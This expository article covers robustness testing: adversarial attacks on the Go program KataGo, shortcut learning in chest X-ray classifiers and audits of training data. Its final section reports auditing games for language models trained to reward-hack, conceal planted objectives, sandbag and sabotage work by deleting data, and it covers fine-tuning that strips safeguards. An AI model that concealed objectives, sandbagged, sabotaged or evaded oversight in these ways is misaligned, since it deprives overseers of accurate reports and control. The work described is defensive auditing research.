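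KataGo looks much stronger in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, but he had a two-stone head start, as the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

### Why years of games had not revealed the weakness

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals practised with it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before them. KataGo's creator, David Wu, wrote in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread begun by RobertJasiek, that the fault behind the ring attack, the misjudging of rings, first came to light in about 2020 or 2021, and that he had found the same fault in other Go programs. The new discovery was that an opponent could create such positions in nearly every game.

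Wu had narrowed down the cause by adding or removing single connections and liberties in board positions and watching how the network's predictions changed. The serious errors appeared when a new connection closed a group into a ring.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's summary of its later work, Wu explained that such rings are rare in self-play, so the network has too few examples to learn from. Self-play produces only the positions that two copies of the same program reach when they play each other. If both copies misjudge rings in the same way, neither learns to use one as a trap.

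Rating games have the same gap. The KataGo project rates its networks by playing them against each other, and by late 2026 it had more than 2.1 million of these games. According to the project's website, the ratings may be slightly inflated because the networks play only other KataGo networks. The rule of three bounds the failure rate only against such opponents, however many games are played.

### Three defences and the opponents that beat them

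From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a patched network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their opponent for another 1,155 processor-days against patched networks. The retrained opponent won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

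Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of Wu's patch and two defences of their own. For one defence, they ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest opponent and then training the opponent against the improved KataGo.

In the other, they changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points on the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

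| Defence | Against opponents used in its training | Against an opponent trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added to self-play | No losses to the original opponent | Lost 56% of games at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a few per cent of games | Lost 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | Not applicable | Lost 78% at 65,536 visits |

All the opponents in the last column won by capturing rings, though the rings differed in size and in the stones inside them. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's training on some of them did not carry over to the others. Convolutional networks are not the only cause of the weakness, because the transformer also lost 2.5 per cent of its games at 512 visits to the original opponent, which had trained only against KataGo.

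One opponent found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and then needed to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbade the capture. This "gift" attack won 91 per cent of games against KataGo at 512 visits, and training the opponent took 6 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the repetition rule. The rule almost never matters, so the network had apparently not learned the one case in which it did.

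The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* reports that a new ring attack on the December 2023 version won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits but 27 per cent at 65,536. After the nine rounds, one attack that took little computing won 81 per cent at 512 visits and 4 per cent at 4,096. Defending against any one known opponent also took fairly little computing. Over the nine rounds, training the opponents took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues concluded that faster ways of finding attacks might let developers train against a large enough collection of them.

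They also suggested training methods that maintain a population of different opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later tested two such methods in another two-player game. The methods made players harder to exploit than training without an opponent did, but a newly trained opponent still beat every one of these players more than half the time. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports similar results for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Opponents trained to exploit an early version of the program won about 1 unit per round on average, and about 0.25 against later versions.

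The KataGo project began using transformer networks for self-play in August 2026, but its website gives no results for them against trained opponents. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues built was also vulnerable to ring attacks, so the change alone is no reason to think that KataGo is now safe from them.

A provable solution includes an answer to every reply the other player could make, so it would remove the need to find an opponent that exposes a flaw. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites the attacks on KataGo as a reason to look for such solutions, but it works on local problems about whether one group of stones can survive, which are much smaller than a whole game.

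### When a search finds nothing

One lost game is enough to prove that KataGo has a weakness, but an attack may fail only because the attacker was weak. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, the opponents from rounds five, six and eight did relatively poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. A tester who relied on those results might have passed those versions. But the final opponent beat all of those versions, even when they used a lot of search, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier opponents had got stuck during training.

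The effect on a tester's judgement can be large. Suppose a tester thinks there is an even chance that a component has a serious weakness, and let d be the probability that the search would find it if it exists. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the weakness is there anyway:

(1 − d)/(2 − d)

If the search would catch the weakness nine times in ten, this probability is about 9 per cent. If it would catch it only one time in ten, the probability is 47 per cent, so the test has barely changed the estimate. A report that "no failures were found" is therefore hard to use without some idea of d, the chance that the search would catch the weakness if it existed.

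Testers rarely know d, but they can report how hard they searched. One of Tseng and colleagues' definitions of robustness is the amount of computing needed to train an opponent that wins. The measured amount is only an upper limit, because a better method may need less computing. Finding a winning opponent also doesn't show how many other weaknesses remain. Wu pointed out that once an opponent has found one kind of ring that wins, its training does little to push it towards others.

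Researchers testing image classifiers have repeatedly run into this problem. An attacker looks for a change to a picture that is too small for people to notice but alters the classifier's label. The usual method repeatedly calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's error, and adjusts the pixels to increase that error. Some defences add a step g that cleans up the picture before it reaches the classifier f. If g works in sudden jumps, as rounding does, the gradient becomes useless and the attack makes no progress. The classifier then looks robust, although pictures that would fool it still exist.

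Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a way around this. The cleaned picture is nearly the same as the original, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can apply g as usual but leave it out when calculating the gradient:

gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at g(x)

The result is inexact but good enough over many small steps. Using this and related techniques, Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all of which were supposed to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradients being useless to attackers. Accuracy on attacked images fell to between 0 and 9 per cent for six of these and to 55 per cent for the seventh. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images, came closest to meeting its original claims, but the classifier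 was still only 47 per cent accurate under attack.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack is too weak to be a good test. For example, an attacker who can change a picture without limit should always succeed, so a success rate below 100 per cent points to a fault in the attack. Random guessing should not find failures that a gradient search misses. These checks are useful for testing the search itself, but other researchers began to treat passing them as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case.

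The pattern recurred with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested defences against prompts designed to make a model break its rules or obey planted instructions, and reported that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, bypassed them.

### If nobody is attacking

A developer could reasonably object that failures like these may never happen unless someone causes them. People used KataGo for years without any harm from the ring attack, and the attack hardly makes the program less useful for practising Go. In a component that only has to handle weather and ordinary traffic, a weakness that took thousands of processor-days to find may be less urgent to fix than a common fault.

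The objection is much weaker where somebody could gain from a failure. Wang and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where similar failures could have dire consequences. Other traders would have an obvious motive to cause them. Attackers might not need the computing power that the first attack took. Pelrine learned the ring attack from game records, and it worked on programs other than the one it was developed against.

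Deliberate and accidental failures are also not always easy to distinguish. Wu noted that shapes like those in the gift attack come up fairly often in real games, but are normally harmless because the moves happen in a different order. Before dismissing an attack as artificial, a developer should therefore check how close ordinary use comes to the conditions the attack needs.

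## Chest X-ray classifiers: finding the fault in the training data

KataGo misjudged rings because its training games contained too few of them. Faults in medical image classifiers often come from the training data too, and they can be easier to trace because people can inspect the X-rays. In 2020 many research teams trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and some reported excellent results on held-out images. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* and concluded that most of the networks' performance came from misleading cues, such as signs of an image's source.

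### COVID images from one source, the rest from another

Several well-known networks were trained on COVID images from one public collection and images of other patients from another. DeGrave and colleagues copied this arrangement, using 408 X-rays from a collection compiled from websites and figures in scientific papers for the COVID cases, and 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for the other patients. A network could therefore predict the diagnosis from any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the cropping or the lettering on the images.

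They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen COVID image higher than a randomly chosen image without COVID. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), which gives a fuller account of the work, reports an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from the same two collections. On X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, the AUC fell to 0.76, so the network lost about half its advantage over guessing.

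The researchers expected a network trained on the Valencia images to do better, because the images with and without COVID came from the same region. It scored 0.995 on held-out images but only 0.70 on the original two collections. The Valencia data were still flawed because the images without COVID came from a single hospital and an earlier project, while the COVID images came from several hospitals.

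DeGrave and colleagues also checked other explanations for the drop. It also occurred with nine other network designs, including some built specially for COVID, and with much simpler models. Some patients with a positive laboratory test might have had no visible signs of disease, which would make the evaluation on new hospitals unfairly hard. But the drop remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID in it.

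### How the researchers identified the cues

They began with saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how much it contributed to the network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but often highlighted the corners of the image, the patient's shoulders, and the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right.

The researchers then trained separate networks to turn an image without COVID into one that would pass for a COVID image, and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease. But they also added or removed lettering and changed the brightness of the borders, which means those features also differed between the two groups.

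Neither method proves that a classifier depends on a particular cue, so the researchers edited the images and ran the classifier again. When they swapped the left-right markers between a COVID image and one without COVID, the classifier's estimated probability of disease for the image without COVID rose from about one in a million to about one half. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size showed that a change this large was very unlikely to happen by chance. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture also raised the estimate, and tests on a random sample of images confirmed both effects.

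To remove the markers, the researchers cropped every image to its central 75 per cent and retrained the network, but it did no better at new hospitals, probably because it could use other cues. They got better results by training a network on COVID and non-COVID images from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period, even with only about a twentieth as many images as the earlier Valencia set. The new network's AUC on the original two collections was 0.80, compared with 0.70 before.

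### Detecting the hospital instead of pneumonia

The problem was known before the pandemic. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained a network to detect pneumonia in X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from both sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

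According to the labels, 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, would give an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. The network's AUC was much lower within each hospital than on the combined test, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. Much of its combined AUC therefore probably came from telling the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from each.

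To test this explanation, they built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5 per cent at each hospital, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the held-out score rose to 0.899 but the Indiana score fell to 0.641, so a developer who looked only at held-out scores would have chosen the network that did worse in Indiana.

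Such cues can also occur in data from a single hospital. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its ward patients without a mistake in 6,254 portable X-rays. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards. The researchers noticed the difference between the machines only when they looked through the images afterwards.

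### Step 1: trace where the images came from

These cases suggest a procedure for post-hoc validation of training data that begins with checking the source of each image. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, show how often researchers had neglected this. They searched for papers on COVID and chest images, found 2,212, and reviewed 61 in detail after excluding those that were irrelevant or poorly documented. They judged none of the models in the 61 fit for clinical use.

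Sixteen of the papers used a set of pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five as a comparison group, often without mentioning the patients' ages. A network could then do well by telling children from adults. Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, distinguish "is it the right data?" from "is the data right?". The children's X-rays could be the wrong data even if every label was correct.

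Roberts and colleagues also found what they call Frankenstein datasets, which people assemble from other datasets and publish under a new name. One of these combined a collection with another that already contained it, so the same images appeared twice. Duplicate images can then end up in both the training and the test data. In one paper, the researchers believed they were testing on outside data, but that dataset included the images they had trained on.

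An auditor therefore needs to know each image's original source, patient, hospital and machine, and how it got its label. The auditor also has to look for duplicates, including cropped or compressed copies, and check that no patient appears in both the training and the test data.

### Step 2: estimate the label errors

Labels for large X-ray collections often come from software that reads radiologists' reports. When doctors checked samples from two widely used collections, only 65 to 80 per cent of the labels were right, according to *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*. Relabelling everything would be too expensive, so auditors need a way to choose which images to check.

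Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a method that compares each label with a classifier's prediction:

1. Divide the data into, say, five parts. Train a classifier on four of them and use it to predict the labels in the fifth. Repeat this until every image has a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it.
2. For each class, average the probability that the classifier gives to that class over the images that carry its label. This average is the threshold for the class.
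3. Count an image as likely to belong to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches more than one, choose the class with the highest probability.

The separate thresholds matter because classifiers are often more confident about common classes. Suppose 100 X-rays have the label "pneumonia" and 900 have the label "clear", with thresholds of 0.70 for pneumonia and 0.90 for clear. An image labelled "clear" with a predicted pneumonia probability of 0.80 counts as likely pneumonia. One with a probability of 0.60 reaches neither threshold, so the method leaves it out of the count. The result might be:

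| Given label | Likely pneumonia | Likely clear | Below both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pneumonia** | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| **Clear** | 40 | 560 | 300 |

The method then scales up the counts in each row to include the images it left out. The 15 becomes 15 × 100/75 = 20, and the 40 becomes 40 × 900/600 = 60. The estimate is therefore 80 wrong labels in 1,000. The auditor sends the 80 images whose labels conflict most with the predictions to a radiologist.

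The calculation assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. This is doubtful for X-rays, because people and software are more likely to miss faint pneumonia than obvious pneumonia. The result also depends on the classifier. One that has learned to recognise the hospital may flag correct labels that do not fit the hospital's usual pattern and accept wrong ones that do. On a standard set of small photographs, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors the method picked out did not match those that people recognised.

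The flagged images are candidates for checking, and some ways of ranking them save a lot of work. In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022) prioritise images whose labels look clearly wrong and put off ambiguous ones, which need several opinions. In simulations, this ordering corrected labels up to four times as effectively as checking images at random.

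### Wrong labels in the test data

Label errors in the test data also make held-out testing unreliable. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Five people then reviewed each flagged item, though only a sample was reviewed for the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, the reviewers confirmed 51 per cent of the flagged errors. Error rates averaged at least 3.3 per cent across the ten sets, ranging from 0.15 per cent for MNIST to about 10 per cent for a collection of sketches.

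For ImageNet, they confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images (about 6 per cent). Experts then checked a sample of the images that the method had not flagged and disagreed with 16 per cent of the labels, which suggests a total error rate closer to 20 per cent. In more than half of those cases, the image contained two things and both labels applied.

Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 ImageNet classifiers using the original labels and then corrected ones. The overall ranking hardly changed, but it nearly reversed on the images whose wrong labels people could correct. On those images, the classifier that agreed most often with the original labels fell to 29th, and the one that had come last rose to first. Larger networks had apparently learned some of the labellers' systematic mistakes. In data with more errors than ImageNet, a developer could therefore choose the wrong model. In an example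 from Bernhardt and colleagues with 40 per cent of labels wrong, one classifier appeared slightly more accurate than another (46.5 against 45.9 per cent) but was less accurate on correct labels (65.8 against 69.9 per cent).

Wrong test labels also limit how low an error rate a test can confirm. If 3 per cent of the labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier will appear to misclassify 3 per cent of the images. The test therefore cannot confirm an error rate of one in a thousand unless someone rechecks by hand the images where the classifier and the labels disagree.

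### Step 3: compare the data with the operating conditions

A dataset with perfect labels may still leave out situations that the component will encounter. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) uses a measure called k-projection coverage. The auditor records the conditions for each image and checks which combinations of values appear for each set of k conditions. With five conditions of four values each, there are 1,024 full combinations but only 160 pairs of values, so checking pairs (k = 2) is manageable.

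Sahu and Carlan apply the measure to test images for road and railway vision systems, but it would also have exposed the problem with the children's X-rays. A table of age group against diagnosis would have shown no young children with COVID and few or no adults without it. Like a behavioural map, the measure includes only the conditions that somebody thought to record. A single image is also enough to cover a combination, however common that combination is in the hospital.

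### Step 4: try to predict the label from what should be irrelevant

An auditor can look for misleading cues by removing the medically relevant part of each image and training a classifier on the rest. If the classifier still does better than guessing, the data contain a cue that another network could use. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from COVID X-rays. A classifier could still identify the source dataset with an AUC of at least 0.92 and predict COVID with an AUC of 0.68. An even simpler test is to rank patients by hospital alone, as Zech and colleagues did.

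*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers built to detect particular cues, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these can separate the COVID images from the others, the dataset has that cue. The classifiers detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. That result doesn't rule out cues for which nobody has built a detector.

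An auditor who finds a cue in the data still needs access to the network and a test like the marker swap to show that the network uses it.

### Step 5: trace a failure to its training examples

When a classifier makes a serious mistake, the auditor may want to know which training examples were responsible. The direct way is to remove an example, retrain the network and see whether the mistake goes away, but nobody can afford to do that for 100,000 images. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) estimate the effect without retraining. Let L(z, θ) be the error on example z when the network's parameters are θ. The influence of training example z on the error for a test image t is

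I(z, t) = −∇L(t, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Each ∇L is the gradient of the error with respect to the network's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error and describes how sharply that error curves around the current parameters. A positive I means giving z more weight in training would increase the error on t. With n training examples, removing z changes the error on t by about −I/n.

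For a model with one parameter, suppose the gradients are 2 for the test image and −3 for the training example, and H is 4. The influence is −2 × (1/4) × (−3) = 1.5. Removing that example from a training set of 1,000 would reduce the error on the test image by about 0.0015.

Koh and Liang tried the method on records of diabetic patients, using a simple statistical model to predict who would return to hospital. They removed most of the children who had not returned, which left four children in the training data, three of whom had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many other children. For one such mistake, the formula gave each of those four children at least 30 times as much influence as the next most influential patient.

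The method is much less reliable for large networks. A network with seven million parameters has an H with about 49 trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The derivation also assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped error surface, which is rarely true of a large network. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Also, a cue such as a hospital's lettering appears in thousands of images, so removing any one image would change very little.

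Another approach scores each training example by how much it improves performance on average when added to different subsets of the data. Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value*, scored 2,000 NIH X-rays this way and asked three radiologists to relabel some of them. Of the 100 images with the lowest scores, 65 had the wrong label, compared with 20 of 100 chosen at random. Removing low-scoring images also improved the classifier. To make the calculation feasible, Tang and colleagues retrained only a simple model that used features from a fixed network, so the scores do not measure how the images would affect the training of the whole network. A high score also did not guarantee a correct label, since 22 of the 100 highest-scoring images were mislabelled.

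### What an audit can establish

An audit of the training data can reveal a flaw in a dataset, and combined with tests on the network, it can explain a failure. In the COVID case, the two image collections differed in their lettering, and changing the lettering changed the network's diagnosis. An audit can also help developers decide what to fix. Collecting COVID and non-COVID images from the same hospitals improved the network, whereas switching to a different network design did not.

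But clean data do not guarantee that a network has learned the intended rule. Many rules may fit the same examples, and some of the misleading ones may reflect real differences between patients. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, for example, so drains often appear in X-rays of collapsed lungs. DeGrave's thesis cites classifiers that relied on the drain, although the patients who most need a diagnosis do not yet have a drain. Correct labels and a single source would not prevent this. Even the network trained on matched images from the same Spanish hospitals gave some weight to areas outside the lungs. Someone who tampers with the data can also try to make the altered examples look ordinary.

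DeGrave and colleagues audited their own copies of published designs, and none of those copies was in clinical use. Their work shows how an audit could find such faults before deployment, but not that their audit prevented any harm. It also suggests that a superficial audit is of little use. Several earlier COVID papers included saliency maps for one to three X-rays and reported no misleading cues.

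### Testing at another hospital

External validation means testing a finished model at a hospital that did not supply its training data. It needs no access to the training data or the model's internals, and it can reveal a problem that nobody suspected. Of the 61 papers that Roberts and colleagues reviewed, 47 tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data.

Epic, a large US supplier of health-record software, developed a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it to warn staff about patients at risk. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. They measured an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83. At the alert threshold they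 studied, the model missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all stays. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The test revealed a serious weakness only after many hospitals had adopted the model, and it could not fully explain the weakness because the model was proprietary. One possible cause resembles the problem with chest drains. The model used treatment information, so it could pick up signs that doctors already suspected an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the model did about as well as guessing when they used only predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture.

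External validation can miss a network's reliance on cues that are present at both the original and the new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at new hospitals, with an AUC of about 0.95 or higher. In both of their main datasets, more of the COVID patients were men, so a network could use sex as a cue and keep some of its accuracy at a new hospital. They concluded that even the AUC of 0.76 at new hospitals probably overstated how well the network recognised the disease.

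A cue can also point towards COVID in one dataset and away from it in another. X-rays taken from front to back, which is common for patients too ill to stand, made up 26 per cent of the images in the original COVID collection and 40 per cent of the NIH images. In the Valencia data, they made up 58 per cent of the COVID images and 5 per cent of the others. A network that had learned this cue from one dataset would be misled by it in the other, so the size of the drop depends on which hospital the tester chooses.

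The number of patients with the disease also affects how precisely a test can measure performance. Only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays from Indiana showed pneumonia, so the 95 per cent interval for the AUC of 0.815 was wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. A test at one small hospital may therefore fail to detect a substantial drop in AUC.

### Practice and regulation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have begun to automate parts of the audit. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes AutoQC, a free set of tools that summarises a collection of X-rays before training and suggests which images a person should check. Basic records still need checking too. *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* reports that hospital staff often enter details such as the body part by hand, and that errors and gaps are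 frequent.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved hundreds of machine-learning medical systems by 2024, most of them for images. DeGrave found evidence of meaningful clinical benefit for only a few. In January 2025, the agency published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, asking manufacturers to describe where their data came from, how they labelled it and how they kept the test data separate. It also asked them to report results for different groups of patients. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but manufacturers have a strong incentive to follow it because the agency decides whether they can sell their devices.

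The European Union's AI Act requires training and test data for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. These requirements do not yet apply.

Hospitals use some software in patient care without FDA review, including prediction tools built into health records. From January 2025, US rules for certified health-record systems required developers to give hospitals information about such tools, including their training data and any external validation. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing that requirement.

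## A language model with a planted objective: what access to training data adds

The faults in the X-ray data were accidents, but an auditor may also have to look for a behaviour that someone deliberately trained into a model, or one that a model has learned to conceal. Researchers study this with auditing games, where one group plants a hidden behaviour in a language model and another group tries to find it. The results suggest that auditors do much better when they can examine the training data. However, a few hundred documents among many millions can be enough to plant a behaviour.

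Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge quantity of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well. Someone who wants to change the model's behaviour can tamper with the data at either stage.

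### A blind audit by four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted the objective of reward hacking in a language model. A model with this objective exploits flaws in the system that grades it during training to get high scores without doing what its developers wanted. They also trained the model to conceal the objective, so the auditors could not discover it simply by asking.

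*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) adds that teams with interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal activity, clearly outperformed the team without access to the training data. That team must therefore have been the one that failed.

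Training data can help because it may contain the source of a behaviour. An auditor who notices an odd habit in a model's answers can search the data for documents on the same subject, and these may explain the habit.

Four teams are too few to show how much access to the training data helped. Only one team lacked it, teams differ in skill, and the winners' interpretability tools may also have helped. The auditors also knew that the model had a hidden flaw, whereas an auditor of an ordinary model would not know whether it had one.

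### Replaying the game with automated auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an automated auditor, a language model that can question the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, an interpretability tool suggested that the target recommended bottled water unusually often, and the auditor confirmed this by questioning the target.

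The automated auditor found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of its runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When Anthropic ran many auditors in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Data search and interpretability tools were both key to success. These runs are better evidence for the value of training data than the result from four human teams, because many runs can start from the same position with different tools. But Anthropic had used the same game while developing the auditor, so the success rates may overstate how well it would do on other models.

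### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A single planted objective may be unusually easy or hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each one in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour, using two methods, which made 56 models in all.

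This concealment training worked well. In a blog post on the project, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that models trained on documents confessed in about 51 per cent of tests before the training and about 2 per cent after the stronger form of it.

An automated auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and one correct guess counted as success, which is a lenient standard. The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which makes the model continue many fragments of text outside the usual chat format.

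The success rate depended heavily on the training method. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. It was 22.2 per cent for the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

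Some tools worked by getting a model to reproduce traces of its training data. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The auditor rarely found this through conversation alone. But when a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated staff from different companies. For models with the weaker concealment training, it identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the method used to plant it.

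The auditor never used a basic version of the text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs where it was available. In other runs, it read summaries that directly described a planted behaviour, but mistook the behaviour for flattery and gave the wrong answer. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than those that develop more diffusely.

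### When some of the models are harmless

Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, so the experiment could not show how often an auditor would accuse a harmless one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five models. Two were sandbaggers, meaning they performed below their real ability on certain tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might mislead the auditors.

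A team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to sort the five models, without knowing how each was trained. They classified one correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three harmless models. The game's organisers then gave them another 80 person-hours and let them train the models further, and they classified two correctly.

Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training to remove sandbagging, which is easier than detecting it. Because they had only one team of auditors, they could not estimate how often their methods would succeed in general.

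Auditors did much better when the models were not trying to escape notice. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditor correctly sorted all five within two hours. The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but its summaries and averages of about 2,100 test conversations obscured them. The person found these examples by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

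### Measuring what the data adds

Some companies let customers fine-tune a language model on their own data. A customer can use this to remove the model's safeguards, even with a dataset in which every example looks harmless by itself. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) measured how well an automated auditor could detect such fine-tuning with different kinds of access. The auditor examined eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, 20 times each.

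The auditor gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10. The table shows the share of harmful models the auditor detected at thresholds that allowed false alarms on 1 or 5 per cent of the harmless ones.

| What the auditor could do | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Question the models before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Run a standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
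| View the training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| View the data and question the models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| View the data, question the models and run the standard requests | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| View the data, question the models and adapt the standard requests | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The auditor detected far more harmful models by viewing the training data than by questioning the models. Many of the models gave harmful answers only to particular kinds of input, and the auditor could learn from the data which inputs to try. It did no better using both methods than viewing the data alone, but it detected more when it could also run the standard requests. When it could adapt those requests to what it had seen in the data, detection rose further at the 1 per cent level, though not at the 5 per cent level.

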